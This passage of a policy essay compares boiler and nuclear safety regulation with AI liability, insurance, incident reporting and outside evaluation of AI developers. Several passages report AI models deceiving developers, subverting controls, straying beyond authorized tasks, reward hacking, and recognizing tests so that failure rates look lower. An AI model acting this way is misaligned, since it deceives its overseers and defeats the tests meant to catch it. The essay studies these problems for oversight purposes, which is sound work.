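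The boiler record does not fully support either side. Trout distinguishes insurance that changes a careless client's behaviour from insurance that clients buy for the expert help that comes with it. Many British boiler owners bought it for the help, so inspections mostly reached owners who already wanted them. AI insurers may likewise find it easier to help a cautious bank than to restrain a reckless start-up.

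Inspecting also carries a legal risk, because in most American states an insurer that inspects carelessly may have to compensate people who get hurt. Logue's research assistants found 171 reported cases of this kind. In those about boilers and similar machinery, insurers lost about as often as they won. Some insurance officials told Logue that this risk made them reluctant to get involved in clients' safety decisions, though he could not check the claim. An insurer that certified a companion chatbot as safe for teenagers would have similar reasons to worry.

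### Who would have to pay?

Few companies will buy insurance against lawsuits they expect to win. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) therefore warns that insurance probably won't make AI companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable. British boiler insurers had the same problem, so they wanted owners to bear more of the liability.

Liability for AI is still unsettled. American software companies usually disclaim responsibility in their contracts with users, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Those contracts don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as pedestrians. Courts may also apply the law on defective products to some AI products, and the judge in the Garcia case let claims of that kind go ahead. Until more cases reach a verdict, insurers have to guess how courts will rule as well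 as what the technology will do.

California chose not to settle the question of liability in its 2025 law on advanced AI. The law caps penalties for breaking its rules at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. These penalties do not compensate victims. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have assigned liability for some catastrophes more clearly. Schwarcz and Wolff think California was right to emphasize reporting, partly because reports would produce data that insurers lack.

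The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. But the EU has revised its general law on defective products to include software, and member countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt the change. A person injured by defective software will not have to prove that the maker was negligent, though proving that the software was defective and caused the injury may still be difficult.

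Making AI companies liable without proof of negligence could cost people more than the extra safety is worth. Geistfeld notes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health insurance. If companies must also insure against the same injuries, customers pay for the second policy through higher prices. This argument is strongest for ordinary injuries, because a catastrophe could bankrupt health insurers too.

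Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what a company owns. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the toll is one million or two. The essay proposes punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's loss. A court could impose them after a smaller accident if the company had also risked a much larger one, so that it would pay something for that risk before a catastrophe bankrupted it.

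### Compulsory cover and the nuclear precedent

Governments could require AI developers to carry insurance, as most American states require of drivers. Trout opposes a broad requirement that covers everyday mistakes, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already discourage many of them. He would require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes with a specialist insurer, preferably a mutual, which would be owned by the developers it insures. Otherwise a rich company could use a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its parent and is unlikely to stand up to it.

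His model is nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large American reactors to buy the most private insurance available, which was then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and Congress capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. These contributions bring the total to roughly $16 billion.

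Trout says that serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and gives much of the credit to insurers, who inspect the plants and rate their safety. But federal regulators also license and inspect every reactor, and the industry set up its own inspection body after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. So the overall record can't show how much of the improvement came from insurance.

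Trout also argues that insurers can price disasters they have rarely seen. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' figure roughly right, but that depends on what counts as serious. American commercial plants have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, and the only meltdown at a large plant was at Three Mile Island. If only meltdowns count, the insurers' estimate was about ten times too high and the government's about five times too low. An insurer that overestimates a danger may still be useful, because it has a reason to look for ways to reduce that danger.

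The cap on liability weakens that incentive. Congress set the cap to encourage investment in nuclear power, but operators and their insurers pay nothing for damage beyond it. A cap on AI liability would have the same effect, and AI disasters might be much larger. If five developers each pledged $10 billion to a shared fund, the $50 billion total would be about 0.3% of the $16 trillion that Trout cites as the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic to the United States. Such a fund could not compensate the victims of a disaster on that scale, so its main value would have to come from preventing one.

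A mutual insurer would have to inspect its members closely. Nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in different regions, so they can share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and keep their methods secret, so they may not want an insurer run by their rivals to see an unreleased model. Independent inspectors bound to secrecy could reduce this problem, but the mutual would still have to be willing to refuse cover to one of its owners.

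An insurer's refusal to cover a company matters only if the company then has to stop operating. British boiler owners did not have to stop, whereas an American nuclear operator must have insurance to keep its licence. If a government made AI insurance compulsory but had no power to halt an uninsured system, the most reckless developer could operate without insurance.

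## Which inspection, standards and reporting rules could govern AI deployment?

Under the steamboat law of 1852, American inspectors could bar a boat from carrying passengers by refusing to certify it. No outside inspector in the United States has comparable power over advanced AI models. As of late 2026, AI has counterparts to most of the remedies for boiler explosions, including incident reports, outside inspectors, tests before release and technical standards. But the American reporting laws cover few incidents, most inspectors work only by invitation, and companies largely decide what counts as passing a test.

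### Which failures must companies report?

Britain's Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 made owners report every explosion, even if it hurt nobody, while American laws on advanced AI require reports of only the worst incidents.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert the authorities. Four kinds of incident count:

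- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk

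A teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot doesn't fit any of these items. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only if OpenAI's models had deceived the company in the way the last item describes. Starting in July 2027, a separate California law on companion chatbots will require operators to report how often they referred users to a crisis service, but not what happened to those users.

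New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The state has already opened registration for the developers the act covers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the trade publication The Paypers. They will also have to publish a safety framework that explains how they test for severe risks and limit them. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban.

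The EU's AI Act covers smaller incidents. It requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which can include a single death. A voluntary code of practice gives them ten days to report after learning of a death that their model may have caused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies and, in serious cases, demand that they withdraw a model.

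Incident reports help only if someone works out what happened. About a third of the older British boiler explosions had no known cause, but the share fell to 3% once engineers like Marten examined the wrecks. After an AI failure, most of the evidence is in logs on the developer's computers. From 2027, SB 53 requires California to publish anonymized summaries of incidents, but it doesn't require any agency to investigate them. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set out the questions that outside investigators should answer when an AI agent acts against people's intentions, and the access they might need. For now, investigators get that access only if the company agrees.

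### Inspectors by invitation

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it requires yearly audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company with a weak framework can pass, much as a boiler could pass in 1838 if it was fit in the inspector's opinion.

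For now, outside inspection of AI in the United States depends mainly on companies' promises. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some developers now let evaluators work inside their offices.

There are good reasons to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Prussia's first boiler inspectors looked only at the outside of a running boiler and missed most of the damage, and testing a finished model has similar limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The danger may also lie in the company's procedures, for instance if its monitoring software doesn't cover every use. Some models can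 also recognize a test and behave differently.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR can publish its findings and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

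Three weeks later, Anthropic used that power heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence. That is much better than silent editing, but outsiders have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

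Even so, a second opinion can be useful. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed an Anthropic report which concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. By then the model had been on sale for about three months, so some of that evidence came from after its release.

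### Who pays the inspectors, and who can silence them?

In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, detailed the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task.

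Transluce accepts no payment for the work, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff and any further access they request. It may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. If Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the restriction on internal models could keep findings about those risks from the public.

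Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement, under which OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The team may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team can report the refusal.

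Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and critics think these arrangements fall short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

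*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable when publication would help attackers, but without a deadline, users could keep relying on a model with a known fault. Researchers who find security holes in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days to fix them before publishing.

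Funding is less of a problem for AI inspectors than it was for boiler inspectors in 1838, when owners paid them for each inspection. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, which should let it work without fees from developers. Goodfire's position is less clear, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

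Even an inspector who takes no fee may want to be invited back. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

The boiler record suggests the lack of authority is the most serious of these problems. British insurers' engineers were competent and found many defects, but an owner who disliked their advice could drop the policy and keep the boiler running. Anthropic compares its METR team to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners work for regulators with legal powers over the banks. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including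 their funding, access and independence.

### A model that failed its test

OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

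OpenAI's decision to shelve the model counts against the claim that nobody acts until people die. OpenAI had a warning in the Hugging Face attack, but that attack had killed no one. The decision also gives a rough idea of how long such caution delays a release. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, only weeks after the shelved model's planned release date, and it cheated less often than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. It is unclear whether OpenAI repaired the old model or already had a better one coming.

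This arrangement is weak because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Another company, or OpenAI under more pressure from a competitor, could have released a model with the same scores. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. In 1852, by contrast, Congress set the boiler test pressure in law, so an owner in a hurry could not lower it.

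### A code for a product that keeps changing

The closest equivalent to the American boiler code of 1914 is a set of technical standards that European standards bodies are writing for the AI Act. Once the EU has approved a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, such as those on risk management or record-keeping. This works rather like the stamp on a boiler, because the company doesn't have to prove its compliance from scratch.

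The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have safety laws, such as lifts, the new date is August 2028. Boiler engineers took about four years to turn the first proposal into a printed code, which was no great problem because a boiler could last for decades. AI developers, however, will have replaced their models many times between the Commission's request and the end of 2027.

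For general-purpose models, companies can follow the code of practice instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta declined. The code mostly describes which risks developers should assess and which records they should keep, and lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. The boiler code could require a safety factor of 5 because engineers agreed on how to measure the strength of steel, but there is no accepted unit for the strength of a chatbot's safeguards.

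### Did the 1838 law fail because it was vague?

In a 2026 law review note, Keith Lindsey draws on the steamboat laws to argue that AI regulators need technical expertise, that a central body should oversee the rules, and that the rules should adapt as the technology changes. He mainly criticizes SB 1047, the California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. He thinks the 1838 steamboat law failed largely because it put off the details of inspection, and that SB 1047 would have repeated the mistake by leaving technical details to a state agency and a new board.

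The explosion rate on the western rivers more than halved in the years after the 1838 law, so the law may not have failed. Its vague wording weakened inspections, and so did the fees that inspectors took from owners. The 1852 law changed both the wording and the fees at once, so its success doesn't show which mattered more.

The comparison between the 1838 law and SB 1047 is also weaker than it looks, because the 1838 law let each inspector apply his own standard, while SB 1047 would have had one expert body write rules for everyone. Massachusetts took much the same approach as SB 1047 with its five-man boiler board, whose work led to the national code. Lindsey wants rules that are both specific and easy to revise, and delegating the details to experts is one of the few ways to get them.

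His case for central oversight has some support, because fragmented enforcement helped the Sultana sail with a damaged boiler. But the large fall in explosions after 1852 came nearly twenty years before Congress put one official in charge of the inspectors.

Lindsey is most convincing on the need for rules to adapt. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that training at that scale would cost about $155 million in 2024 but only $31 million by 2029. The law would have stopped covering equally powerful models as computing got cheaper. SB 53 keeps the operations threshold and drops the cost threshold, which fixes that problem but still leaves out a model that becomes dangerous with less computing. California's first boiler rules had a similar gap, since they exempted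 farm boilers until 1925.

Lindsey also notes that the steamboat laws came to govern how people used boats as well as how they built them, licensing engineers and limiting passenger numbers. The same AI model can draft a recipe or run a company's payments, so a rule that covers only training will miss much of the danger.

### What a pressure test can do that an AI test can't

When a boiler holds at 165 psi, the inspector knows it would also hold at 110 psi that day, because lower pressure puts less stress on every plate. AI tests don't allow this kind of inference, because a model that handles a very difficult conversation about suicide may still fail in an easier one with different wording. Testers can therefore only sample its behaviour.

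If a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails once in 1,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. So 3,000 clean tests are decent evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is much lower. A model that handles a million conversations a day could still fail in hundreds of them. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

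Safety tests may not resemble real tasks closely enough to keep a model from recognizing them. Earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models' awareness of being tested affects their behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never in a test it recognizes, and it recognizes nine tests out of ten. Testers would then see a failure rate of only 0.5%. A boiler owner could remove extra weights from a safety valve before an inspection, but the boiler itself did not behave differently because it was being inspected.

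Pressure tests had limits too. The boiler at Durham exploded six months after passing one, so inspectors also had to crawl inside. The AI counterpart to this internal inspection is to read a model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering), examine its training data, or study the numbers inside it. These methods are much less mature than tapping a plate with a hammer, because researchers often can't say what a pattern inside a model means, whereas an inspector knew that a thin plate was dangerous.

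Software also changes faster than a boiler. OpenAI may well replace the model Apollo Research starts with before Apollo's four months there end, and a yearly audit in Illinois will cover several generations of models. One answer is to inspect the company and its procedures on a regular schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) worked this way. It assessed whole companies, including their most capable internal models and how the companies monitored them, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated regardless of model releases. The companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

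The most serious difference between boilers and AI is that some AI harms might be impossible to correct. More than a thousand boilers had exploded before Marten tabulated the causes, but society survived each explosion and could change the rules. If an AI system could cause a disaster from which society did not recover, people could not learn to prevent it by waiting for it to happen. We can't use the boiler record to estimate how likely such a disaster is.

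### Is AI a normal technology?

Whether the boiler record is a good guide depends partly on what AI turns out to be. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations are slow to change how they work. They expect people to keep control through familiar means, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system may do.

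Narayanan and Kapoor would keep most of the boiler remedies. They favour incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and they want society to be better able to absorb failures and recover. They put less trust in tests of a model on its own, because its safety depends on how it is used. A model that writes a persuasive email, for instance, can't detect whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, since that could leave everyone dependent on those companies.

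The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes superhuman AI arriving within a few years, replied that AI is already spreading much faster than electricity did, and that controls designed for weaker systems may not work on stronger ones. On this view, inspection has to begin during training, because a company could lose control of a model before releasing it. Technical codes might also be written too late to help. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the first serious failure of a superhuman system to kill everyone. They want an international ban on building one, and inspectors would then be useful mainly for enforcing it.

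METR's November 2026 assessment gives the critics some support. According to NPR, it was about Anthropic's use of AI to significantly speed up the development of its models, and it raised fears that AI might soon build more powerful models on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that progress in a laboratory differs from change in the wider economy, but that does little to ease concerns about accidents that begin in a laboratory, such as the one that reached Hugging Face.

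Narayanan and Kapoor are on the opposite side of this argument from the AI Futures Project, but in a joint essay in late 2025 they and members of the project endorsed transparency, auditing and reporting. They also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if very powerful general systems arrived and spread soon. A government can therefore require outside inspection without settling the argument, though it has to take a side when it decides whether to let developers build systems that no one knows how to test.

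### Which norms does the boiler record support?

A deployment norm is a rule or settled expectation about what a developer must show before and during public use of a system. The ratings below cover only the boiler evidence, and the last column gives the main reason that evidence might not apply to AI.

| Candidate norm | Boiler finding | Strength of evidence | Main doubt about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
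| Developers cannot refuse outside inspection | Germany inspected every boiler and had the lowest death rate of four countries | Fairly strong, though countries used boilers differently | Inspectors may not recognize a danger |
| Inspectors do not depend on the developer for pay or access | Explosions on the western rivers fell about 70% after government salaries replaced owners' fees | Moderate, because other rules changed too | Few experts have no ties to developers |
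| A model must pass a test with a pass mark fixed in advance, and again after major changes | The same fall followed the first compulsory water tests | Moderate, for the same reason | Tests only sample behaviour |
| Independent investigators examine serious failures and publish the causes | Examining wrecks showed that most explosions had ordinary, preventable causes | Strong for finding causes, weak for reducing deaths | Developers hold the evidence |
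| Public money pays for experiments that make systems fail safely | The Franklin Institute disproved false theories by bursting boilers | Strong for knowledge, weak for reducing deaths | Models may behave differently in experiments |
| New systems start with narrow permissions and gain more as they prove safe | The 1852 law and later codes kept working pressure well below bursting pressure | Weak to moderate, since crews often exceeded the limit | No accepted measure of a safety margin |
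| Users cannot switch off essential safeguards | Crews overloaded safety valves until inspectors could lock one | Weak, with a clear mechanism but no separate figures | Anyone can alter a downloaded model |
| Developers follow one technical code, which experts revise often | Boilers became safer in the decades after the 1914 code | Weak, because electricity and better boilers also helped | Models change faster than committees work |

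Compulsory inspection has the strongest evidence behind it, but no American state will require it of AI developers until 2028, when Illinois will. The law on incident reporting is further along, but the evidence that reporting saves lives is weaker, because boiler explosions in Britain had become less common before Parliament made owners report them. Reporting is still worth having because it costs little and helps inspectors learn what to look for.

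A fixed pass mark would be easiest to try on a narrow use, such as conversations about suicide and self-harm. In OpenAI's own tests, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9% between two versions of its chatbot. A regulator could have set a maximum failure rate of 10% for any chatbot open to teenagers and had outsiders choose and score the conversations. If the outsiders had got the same results as OpenAI, the first version would have failed and the second would have passed.

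The 10% figure is arbitrary. The regulator would need to lower it as models improved, and change the test conversations so that developers couldn't train for them. But the rule would apply only where the danger was greatest. A company whose chatbot failed could keep offering it to adults while fixing it, just as a steamboat that could not carry passengers could still carry freight under the older, weaker rules.
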